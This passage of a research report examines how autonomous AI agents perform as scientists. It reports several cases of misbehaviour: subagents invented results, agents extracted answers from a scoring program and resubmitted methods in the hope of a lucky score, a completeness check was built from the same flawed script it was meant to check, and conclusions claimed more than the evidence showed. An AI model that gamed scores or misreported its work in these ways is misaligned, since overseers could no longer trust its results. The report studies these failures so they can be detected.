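The other question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space". To find a direction in this space, a researcher trains a model to be more formal, for example, and subtracts the original model's internal numbers from the trained model's. The task required a method of this kind, evidence about whether the traits are independent, and a test of whether they affect a behavior the agent hadn't trained directly.

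The agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. After the first method gave some basic positive results, it dropped the other two and ended its exploration after about five hours. Its original aim was to show that traits carry over to untrained behavior, but it abandoned this aim when an early test found no effect. It then replicated the negative result on larger models and on a second model family.

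Later, the agent compared its approach with a rival method under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. It spent its remaining time on a nine-hour test of a new method, which also failed, and it recorded that failure too. In a progress report, Africa noted that each rejected hypothesis was replaced by a narrower and duller one.

Africa's review raises doubts about what the experiments could show. The five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) seemed hand-picked, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The main measure counted how many of a model's words appeared on a list for each trait. If an agent trains a model on formal text and then counts formal words, the model may score well without becoming more formal in other ways.

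One finding interested both Africa and the evaluators. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other situations. The agent trained models on only the style of such answers and found no broad misbehavior. But Africa thought this was largely because the training sets were small, since the effect is hard to produce in the first place. As with TabPFN, the experiment may have been too weak to show an effect that exists.

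### Engineering and honesty

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from the OpenClaw bug. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU hours and produced complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

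Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, and found no significant reward hacking and no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents started with ambitious claims and replaced them with negative results. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check such work, caught all five before they reached the final paper. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

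The evaluators counted a paper as reward hacking only if it deceived a reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result is a similar fault. Africa wrote that the Personas results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", which an agent can disclose.

The agents reported their work honestly, which rules out some of the errors in other pipelines, such as invented data and unreported runs. The error in the TabPFN paper comes after the experiments, when the paper states a general rule based on several failures. A reader could still miss it after tracing every number to its source and counting every experiment in the log.

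### A reviewer that rejected every draft

Readers can see that false step in the finished paper, and the agent's own reviewer noticed it. Each agent could call on a reviewer subagent that saw only the PDF and the NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms.

| Paper | The expert's criticism | The agent's own reviewer |
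|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't justify a general claim | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed test repeats earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf, and the results largely confirm what researchers expected |
| Personas | The traits seem hand-picked | The traits are the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
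| Personas | The writing is dense and full of hedges | One hedged passage runs to 40 lines and argues with imaginary reviewers |

The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the basic design. This was partly because the reviewer listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose lenient reviews recommended accepting early drafts.

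Caveats can't replace a missing experiment, though they can make a paper more honest. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations so thoroughly but still gave it the lowest possible score. To address the reviewer's main objection, the agent could either restrict its conclusion to the signals it had tested or search for better ones. About 59% of its budget for model fees was unspent when the run ended, so it could have paid for a new search.

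The evaluation may have encouraged the general claim, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it hadn't found an answer. The claim that no internal signal helps sounds more like a discovery than the finding that six signals failed, which is a thin result for a NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a paper may have led the agent to write one about negative results, but they think a human researcher would have changed course much earlier.

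They also consider whether developers could use such reviewers to train better research agents. The repeated rejections suggest that a model can recognize a bad paper more easily than write a good one. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, as with the built-in reviewer at Siegen. The agents' reviewer was also too generous, mostly rating the papers weak rejects.

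### How far the result extends

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not blinded. Stephan Rabanser worked on both the TabPFN paper and the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's leaders have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely, and they list this as a possible bias. They have published the reviews so others can check their interpretation. The central criticism of the TabPFN paper doesn't depend on the grader's taste.

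The agents may also have performed below their potential. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost part of its working memory each time. The two runs had similar problems despite this difference.

To test whether the software or the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative finding honestly and found a dataset with a real-world shift. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for the writing. Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution. They don't report a score from the original authors for this paper.

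Before seeing any results, twelve of the coauthors had predicted what would happen. Their forecasts were too pessimistic about the engineering and about honesty.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors rate the paper a weak accept or better | Median probability of 30% | No |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
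| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| The agent p-hacks or reports selectively | 7 of 11 expected it | No clear case |
| The agent misreports or lies about an experiment | 4 of 11 expected it | Only subagents, and the main agent caught them |

Kirgis and colleagues plan to continue with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't include Fable 5 at first because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in AI research.

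*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers by autonomous agents that also chose their own questions. Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every paper twice. On a five-point scale, they gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the paper's main answer from its design. The results seem mostly correct but narrow, which is the opposite of the TabPFN paper's weakness. No human experts took part in these reviews, so the scores are weak evidence.

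### A physics problem with a known answer

An agent can also claim too much when it explains a positive result. Eulig (2026) tested this in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* with a problem from particle physics. In a computer simulation, either an electron or a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, flies past a light detector buried in ice. Both cause flashes of Cherenkov light, which charged particles give off when they move through ice faster than light does. The agent has to find out whether the arrival times of the photons (particles of light) at one detector can distinguish muons from electrons.

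A muon flies in a straight line, and one short stretch of its path sends light directly to the detector. Many of its photons therefore arrive within a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of the first one, and a few stragglers follow. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives spread over about ten nanoseconds. A good way to distinguish the two is the early fraction:

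early fraction = photons that arrive within 1 ns of the first photon / all detected photons

When the particle passes 10 meters from the detector, the early fraction is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 meters, the detector receives about four photons per particle, too few for a reliable comparison in one run of 50 particles.

Eulig argues that evaluators should score three things separately. Task outcome is whether the agent got the correct result. Mechanism fidelity is whether its explanation is correct under all the conditions it claims to cover. Epistemic honesty is whether the agent states its uncertainty and revises its claims when the data contradict them. The outcome may be enough if a company will apply a classifier only to the kind of data it was tested on. A scientific claim usually also covers conditions that nobody has tested, and the explanation determines what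 people should expect in those conditions.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, with four versions of the instructions. Eulig then looked for runs where repeating the agent's method gave the same result, but the agent's explanation contradicted its data or its claim went beyond the conditions that supported it.

| What the agent received | Runs | Correct result, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
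| The research question alone | 5 | 3 |
| The question and a five-step procedure | 5 | 0 |
| The definition of the early fraction and its physics | 5 | 0 |
| Two candidate measures and a partly false background | 5 | 1 |

All five agents that received the definition of the early fraction computed it correctly, chose a suitable time window and noticed that the results at 25 meters were unreliable. None of the five agents that received only the question chose the early fraction as their main measure. As in the shadow evaluations, the agents were much better at carrying out a specified analysis than at finding the right one.

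The zero for the five-step procedure doesn't mean that those agents understood the physics. Three of them simply counted photons and one used a statistical classifier. None of the four offered a mechanism for its final choice, and Eulig's rule doesn't count an agent as having a wrong explanation if it gives none.

### The wrong time window

The three agents with a wrong mechanism in the open-ended version all noticed that early light matters, but mistakenly defined "early" relative to the length of the event. They measured the share of photons that arrive in the first 20% to 25% of the time between the first and last photon.

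Suppose a muon produces ten photons, four within the first nanosecond, six within five nanoseconds and the last after 20. An electron produces 100 photons, 17 within the first nanosecond, 97 within 15 nanoseconds and the last after 60.

| Measure | Muon | Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Share within 1 ns of the first photon | 40% | 17% |
| Share in the first quarter of the event | 60% (first 5 ns) | 97% (first 15 ns) |

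The muon has the sharper start, but the electron scores higher on the relative measure. The electron produces so many photons that one is more likely to be very late. A very late photon makes the event longer, so the first quarter of the event includes almost all the photons.

The agents' data followed this pattern. At 10 meters, a typical electron produced 114 photons and a typical muon 14, and the relative measure averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. At 25 meters, where the numbers of photons were similar, it averaged 0.51 for both. The measure separated the particles at close range, and the agents correctly reported that it stopped working farther away. But they interpreted the difference to mean that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, when the opposite is true. None of them computed the share within a fixed nanosecond, which would have shown the error.

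The count of three in five depends on how one reads the reports. Two agents wrote explicitly that electrons concentrate photons in the "leading edge", meaning the very first light. The third, in the passage Eulig quotes, wrote only that electrons have a higher early fraction, which is true for the relative measure. All three also presented another quantity, such as the median arrival time, as their main measure. Only Eulig classified the runs.

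### One run in full

The clearest example is run 19, in which the background information given to the agent contained a planted error. According to that information, electrons should have a higher early fraction than muons. Muons should also have more spread-out arrival times, which is true at 20 and 25 meters but barely true at 10. The agent had to compute both measures at three distances and choose the better one.

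It found these early fractions:

| Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The agent correctly rejected the planted error, as did the other four agents with the same instructions. It would have passed an honesty test that ended there.

The agent then chose the other measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times. It argued that a muon emits light all along its path, so the geometry alone spreads the arrival times over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It also dismissed the early fraction, saying that its direction was not reliable.

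The agent's own numbers contradict both statements. At 10 meters, the standard deviation was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, so the muon value was far below the claimed 10 to 15. The geometric explanation predicts the largest difference at this distance, but there was almost none. The early fraction was higher for muons at all three distances. The gap was small at 25 meters, which gave the agent some reason to distrust the early fraction there, but no reason to say that the direction of the gap changed.

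Eulig tested the geometric explanation on data from many runs. Removing the latest 5% of photons in each event reduced the muons' standard deviation at 10 meters from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Most of the spread comes from late photons, such as light scattered by the ice and light from electrons that the muon knocks loose. If the whole path caused the spread, removing so few photons would not shrink it so much.

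The agent's measure separates the particles at 20 and 25 meters, so an evaluator who tested it only at those distances would count the run as a success. But the measure fails at close range, where a physicist who relied on the explanation would expect it to work best.

### Testing the explanation at another distance

Eulig proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The evaluator turns the agent's explanation into a prediction, such as "muons have the larger spread", and tests it under conditions the agent didn't use to support the claim. In run 19, the prediction of a spread above 10 nanoseconds fails at 10 meters, and the agent's own table already contained the data for the test.

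This check caught run 19 and three of the eight runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which Eulig had added to see whether the problem was specific to Claude. Those three Gemini runs had a correct result with a wrong mechanism. Two of them used the five-step procedure, under which Claude had no such cases. The error therefore isn't unique to Claude, but one Gemini run per model and version is too few to estimate how common it is.

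The check did not catch the three agents that used the relative time window, because they had limited their claims to close range. For these agents, Eulig computed the proper early fraction from the same data and showed that muons, not electrons, were ahead. An evaluator can do this only when the correct measure is already known, which is not the case in new research. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their success on all seven cases doesn't show how well they would work on others.

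The check can also give a misleading result by chance. One Gemini agent claimed that a muon's long path makes its arrival times more spread out. Muons had the larger spread at 10 and 20 meters, but the order reversed at 25 meters, and the agent still called the measure robust. The check flagged the claim for this reversal. However, when Eulig combined the data from many runs, muons again had the larger spread at 25 meters. The agent was wrong to dismiss a contradiction in its data, but the contradiction was probably noise. Even at 10 meters, the order reversed in 10 of 25 separate runs, so a single run of 50 particles is little better than chance at showing which spread is larger. An evaluator who tests an explanation under new conditions needs enough data to distinguish a failed prediction from noise.

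## Why plausible steps do not guarantee a valid conclusion

The physics agents and the TabPFN agent did most of their work competently and still drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. The table compares the main fault in each of seven cases. The last column describes what would happen if a reader checked each step separately, with the instructions for that step at hand.

| Case | What looked right | What was wrong | Where the fault shows | Would checking each step alone catch it? |
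|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-fold experiment at Siegen | A sensible plan and a program that ran | The code never changed the setting under test | The code, next to the plan | Yes |
| Accepted workshop paper | A modest negative result | Most test questions were also in the training set | The data and the code that generates them | Yes |
| Misattributed numbers | Real numbers from real runs | The numbers belonged to other runs or metrics | The result files, next to the paper | No |
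| Selection by test score | Continuing with the best experiment | The test score guided the choice | The trace log and the selection code | Rarely |
| Forking paths in human research | One reasonable test with correct arithmetic | Other data would have led to a different test | No artifact | No |
| AI analysts with opposing beliefs | A defensible analysis, accurately reported | The agent picked it from 100 after seeing the results | The log of all 100 analyses | No |
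| TabPFN paper | Six honest negative results | A claim about every possible signal | The paper itself | No |

### Four conditions for a valid conclusion

For the evidence to support a conclusion as broadly as the paper states it, a study has to meet four conditions:

1. Correctness: every step does its job properly.
2. Consistency: all the steps refer to the same experiment.
3. Independence: the choice of experiments and analyses doesn't depend on the results, or the paper accounts for it if it does.
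4. Scope: the claim is no wider than the evidence.

A study that meets all four can still report a false positive, but its p-value then gives an honest measure of that risk.

The e-fold experiment and the workshop paper fail on correctness, and misattributed numbers fail on consistency. Selection by test score, forking paths and the AI analysts' reports fail on independence. The TabPFN paper fails on scope. Some cases have more than one fault. The workshop paper, for example, also fails on consistency, because it described a different penalty from the one in its code.

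*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an inconsistent result reported by Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, on a task that required matching images with captions in both directions. One version of the agent's model found the right caption for 79.0% of images but the right image for only 0.1% of captions. Another version found the right image for 79.26% of captions but the right caption for only 0.1% of images. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method. Both numbers were real, but no version of the model achieved both. The researchers noticed this and threw out the result.

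Checking steps one at a time tests only whether each step is correct. Suppose two researchers study the customer messages from the earlier example. One decides in advance to train on short messages first. The other tries twenty orderings, looks at the test scores and chooses the same one. Both have the same program, with 86% accuracy and a p-value of 0.02. A reader who inspects these items one at a time must judge both studies the same way, but only the first researcher can take the p-value at face value.

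Widening a conclusion's scope can also make it invalid, even though the experiments stay the same. The six failed experiments in the TabPFN run support the conclusion that those six signals didn't help, but not that no signal helps.

Choosing an ordering and writing a conclusion are also steps, but checking them requires comparing parts of the study with one another. A reader needs the other nineteen scores to judge the choice and the full list of experiments to judge the conclusion. With forking paths, even the complete log is not enough to judge the conclusion.

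### How errors add up over ten steps

Correctness alone is hard to achieve in a long study. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, or about 60%.

For all ten steps to be correct in 95% of studies, each step would have to be correct about 99.5% of the time. Some errors don't affect the conclusion, so the share of studies with a sound result could be higher than 60%. It could also be lower, because a study with ten correct steps can still fail on the other three conditions.

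The figure also depends on how errors are related and whether anyone corrects them.

| Assumption about the errors | Chance that all ten steps end up correct |
|---|---|
| No study ever contains more than one error | 50% |
| Errors are independent | 60% |
| Errors are independent, and the agent later repairs half of them | 78% |
| One shared cause makes all ten steps fail together | 95% |

Errors often share a cause. An agent that misunderstands the question may choose the wrong data, write the wrong program and misread the output. The same number of errors then affects fewer studies than if the errors were independent.

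Errors are harder to detect when the check repeats them. Claude Fable 5 left four planned runs out of its launch script, then took the list for its completeness check from the same script, so the check passed. Having a second agent check the work may also help less than expected. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks from ten scientific fields, different agents tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, with a median correlation of 0.77 between two agents' scores. This makes independent errors less likely, though it doesn't prove that the agents make the same mistakes.

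Shared errors do the most damage when they all favor the same result. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that pipelines start from a literature with too many positive findings and then amplify this bias. Chauhan assumes that literature search multiplies the bias by 1.4, text generation by 1.3 and automated review by 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.18. If the biases reinforce one another, the true factor could be higher.

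These multipliers are rough guesses based on research in neighboring areas, and nobody has measured them in a pipeline. They also can't apply literally to Chauhan's own example from psychology, where about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful but only about 36% of findings held up in a large replication project. That gap is 56 percentage points, and even if a search returned only positive papers, it would be at most 64. The general argument is still reasonable, because several mild preferences for positive results can add up even if each looks harmless.

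Later corrections help most when the agent looks for errors regardless of the result. Suppose 100 studies test useless methods, and 40 of the studies contain an error. The error makes the method look good in 20 of these and bad in the other 20. If the agent rechecks only the disappointing results, it repairs 20 studies, and the share without errors rises from 60% to 80%, but all 20 remaining errors make a useless method look good.

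### Partial scores and complete experiments

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) measures how often agents get a whole experiment right. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers presented at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. For each task, an agent received a research question, a general description of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write and run the code, and draw a conclusion. A language model compared the work with the original study, and a separate test showed whether the code ran.

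The table gives the results for the two highest-ranked agents, which both used the OpenHands agent software.

| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design criteria met | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Parts of the implementation correct | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code ran | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion correct | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All correct, and the code ran | 0.5% | 0.4% |

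Agents scored roughly 20% to 35% at best on single aspects of an experiment, but no more than 0.5%, or about two tasks, on complete experiments that ran.

The partial scores don't simply multiply as in the ten-step calculation, although the drop looks similar. The design and implementation scores measure the share of criteria met, not the share of tasks passed. An agent could meet 20% of the criteria in every task without completing any of them.

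An agent's partial successes can also be unrelated to one another. Code from Amazon's Nova Pro ran in about 15 of the 56 tasks that the researchers tested this way, but it wasn't a correct implementation in any of those. The o3-mini agent reached the right conclusion much more often than it got the whole experiment right. Kon and colleagues explain that agents can write plausible conclusions without a valid experiment behind them. An agent may guess a true conclusion or remember it from training, but its own evidence doesn't support it.

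These results describe agents from early 2025. The conference version by Kon, Ding and colleagues (2026), also titled *EXP-Bench*, repeats the 0.5% figure, so that result is no more current despite the later date. *ResearchClawBench* tests whether newer agents can rediscover published findings, and the best agent averaged 21.5 points. Those points measure quality, not success rate, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't show how much agents have improved.

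### Whether better models will solve the problem

Many of the models in these studies are now outdated, and their errors might disappear as models improve. Coding failures have largely disappeared already. Five of the twelve experiments at Siegen never produced a working program. No coding failure stopped a run in the 2026 shadow evaluations, although Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in the agent software.

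The counts alone are weak evidence, because two runs would both succeed about a third of the time even if the failure rate were still five in twelve. The amount of work is better evidence, since each agent in the shadow evaluations kept a large project going for six days.

Results from *ResearchGym* also suggest that the main difficulty has shifted from executing ideas to sticking with promising ones. *ResearchGym* tested whether an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, could improve on existing methods in five research tasks. Even when the agent was told the main idea of the published solution, it didn't beat the existing methods on any task. In one attempt, a component that was supposed to generate training data never produced any. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, could execute its plans but gave up on promising ideas too early.

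Newer agents still make some simple mistakes. Both papers in the shadow evaluations exceeded the NeurIPS limit of nine pages, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Greater capability should mainly remove errors that produce a clear signal. A crash produces an error message, and a program can test for overlap between training and test data. An agent can also compare each number in its paper with the result files. The benchmark of 15 open problems already shows progress on mismatched numbers, with GPT-6 Astra passing the integrity check more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

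Selecting an analysis by its result gives no sign of error, because the code runs and the result looks better. Competent people make this error too. In the red-card study, the analysts' expertise didn't readily explain their different results. A more capable agent may know more about the danger of selection, but it can also run more analyses for the same money. At the immigration experiment's cost per analysis, 1,000 analyses would cost about $17.

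Easy repetition of one experiment inflates results relatively little, because the inflation from picking the best of many equally good runs grows slowly with the number of runs. Easy variation of the analysis is more dangerous, since defensible analyses of the immigration data gave results ranging from strongly negative to positive. An agent that knows a dataset well might predict which analysis will give the desired answer and run only that one. The log would then contain a single analysis, as in the garden of forking paths.

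Overly broad claims may come partly from an agent's limited capability and partly from pressure to produce an impressive paper. The TabPFN agent's own reviewer identified the problem, but the agent didn't adequately address the criticism. A more capable agent might respond better, but the pressure would remain.

### Successes on tasks with a fixed score

The strongest evidence that agents can already do useful research comes from tasks where a program scores the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

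The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is 60% accurate, and the strong student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Both PGR scores come from test data not used for training.

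But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring program by submitting the same predictions twice with one label changed and checking which version scored higher. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks.

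The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, but lucky seeds are unlikely to explain most of the lead, because the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 would be almost 15 percentage points with the accuracies in the example. Tests on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks after the researchers adjusted its settings, while a second method worked only on mathematics. Another leading method raised the score by 0.5 points in a test with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, but that improvement could be due to chance.

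Two members of that team later worked on a study with better protection against selection. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours.

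Every method received a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another scores √(0.64 × 0.16), or 32%. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

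The agents never saw the test questions. Before training, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change afterward, and another model checked that the code matched the description. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using a benchmark hidden from the agents. The final test was Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior in conversation, and the researchers did not use its results to make any choices.

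On the hidden benchmark, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviors. If the methods had no effect beyond the benchmarks the agents could optimize, and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. The selected methods also did better in almost all the Petri audits.

The comparison with people is weaker. The best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but those researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is too high. In both studies, researchers working with Anthropic tested Anthropic's own models as research agents.

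Agents still tried to benefit from luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts.

In *ResearchGym*, the GPT-5 agent made 15 attempts across five tasks and beat the existing methods once. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that this run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also surpassed the published solution, though the details are less clear-cut.

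| | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Published solution | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

Higher is better on both metrics. The agent scored 27% above the published solution on the first and 13% below it on the second. The two ratios average 1.07, which supports the claim only if a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on the other. The agent also scored below the best existing method on the second metric, so the run would have received zero under Chen and colleagues' scoring rule.

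The run is still an achievement, because the agent found a new method without seeing the published one. But the agent could call the scoring program while it worked, so some of the gain may come from selection. The other 14 attempts also show that a user couldn't have relied on such a result.

### What a fixed score provides and what it leaves open

In these three studies, the task provided much of what makes a conclusion valid. A separate program calculated the scores, which made it harder for an agent to credit its method with a number from another experiment, but Claude Code still combined the scores of two incompatible models in *ResearchGym*. Many coding errors also lowered the score, which gave the agent a reason to fix them. People had chosen the measure of success in advance, which limited the claim to something like "this method improves these scores".

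A fixed score doesn't keep an evaluation independent of the agent if the agent can query the test set without limit, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. The hidden benchmark and the final audit gave Chen and colleagues results that the agents had not been able to optimize.

A fixed score also doesn't show whether an improvement extends beyond the benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize. Even several benchmarks cover only part of what matters. The researchers tested general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have harmed other abilities unnoticed. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

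A high score also doesn't confirm the agents' description of how their methods work, even though they had to give it before they saw the results. In the physics experiment, some agents separated the particles correctly but gave the wrong reason.

Finally, many research questions have no suitable score. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize if a harmful behavior is so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it. General claims are also hard to score. Testing the TabPFN agent's detector on a hidden collection of datasets could have measured how well it worked, but could not have shown that every detector based on internal signals would fail.
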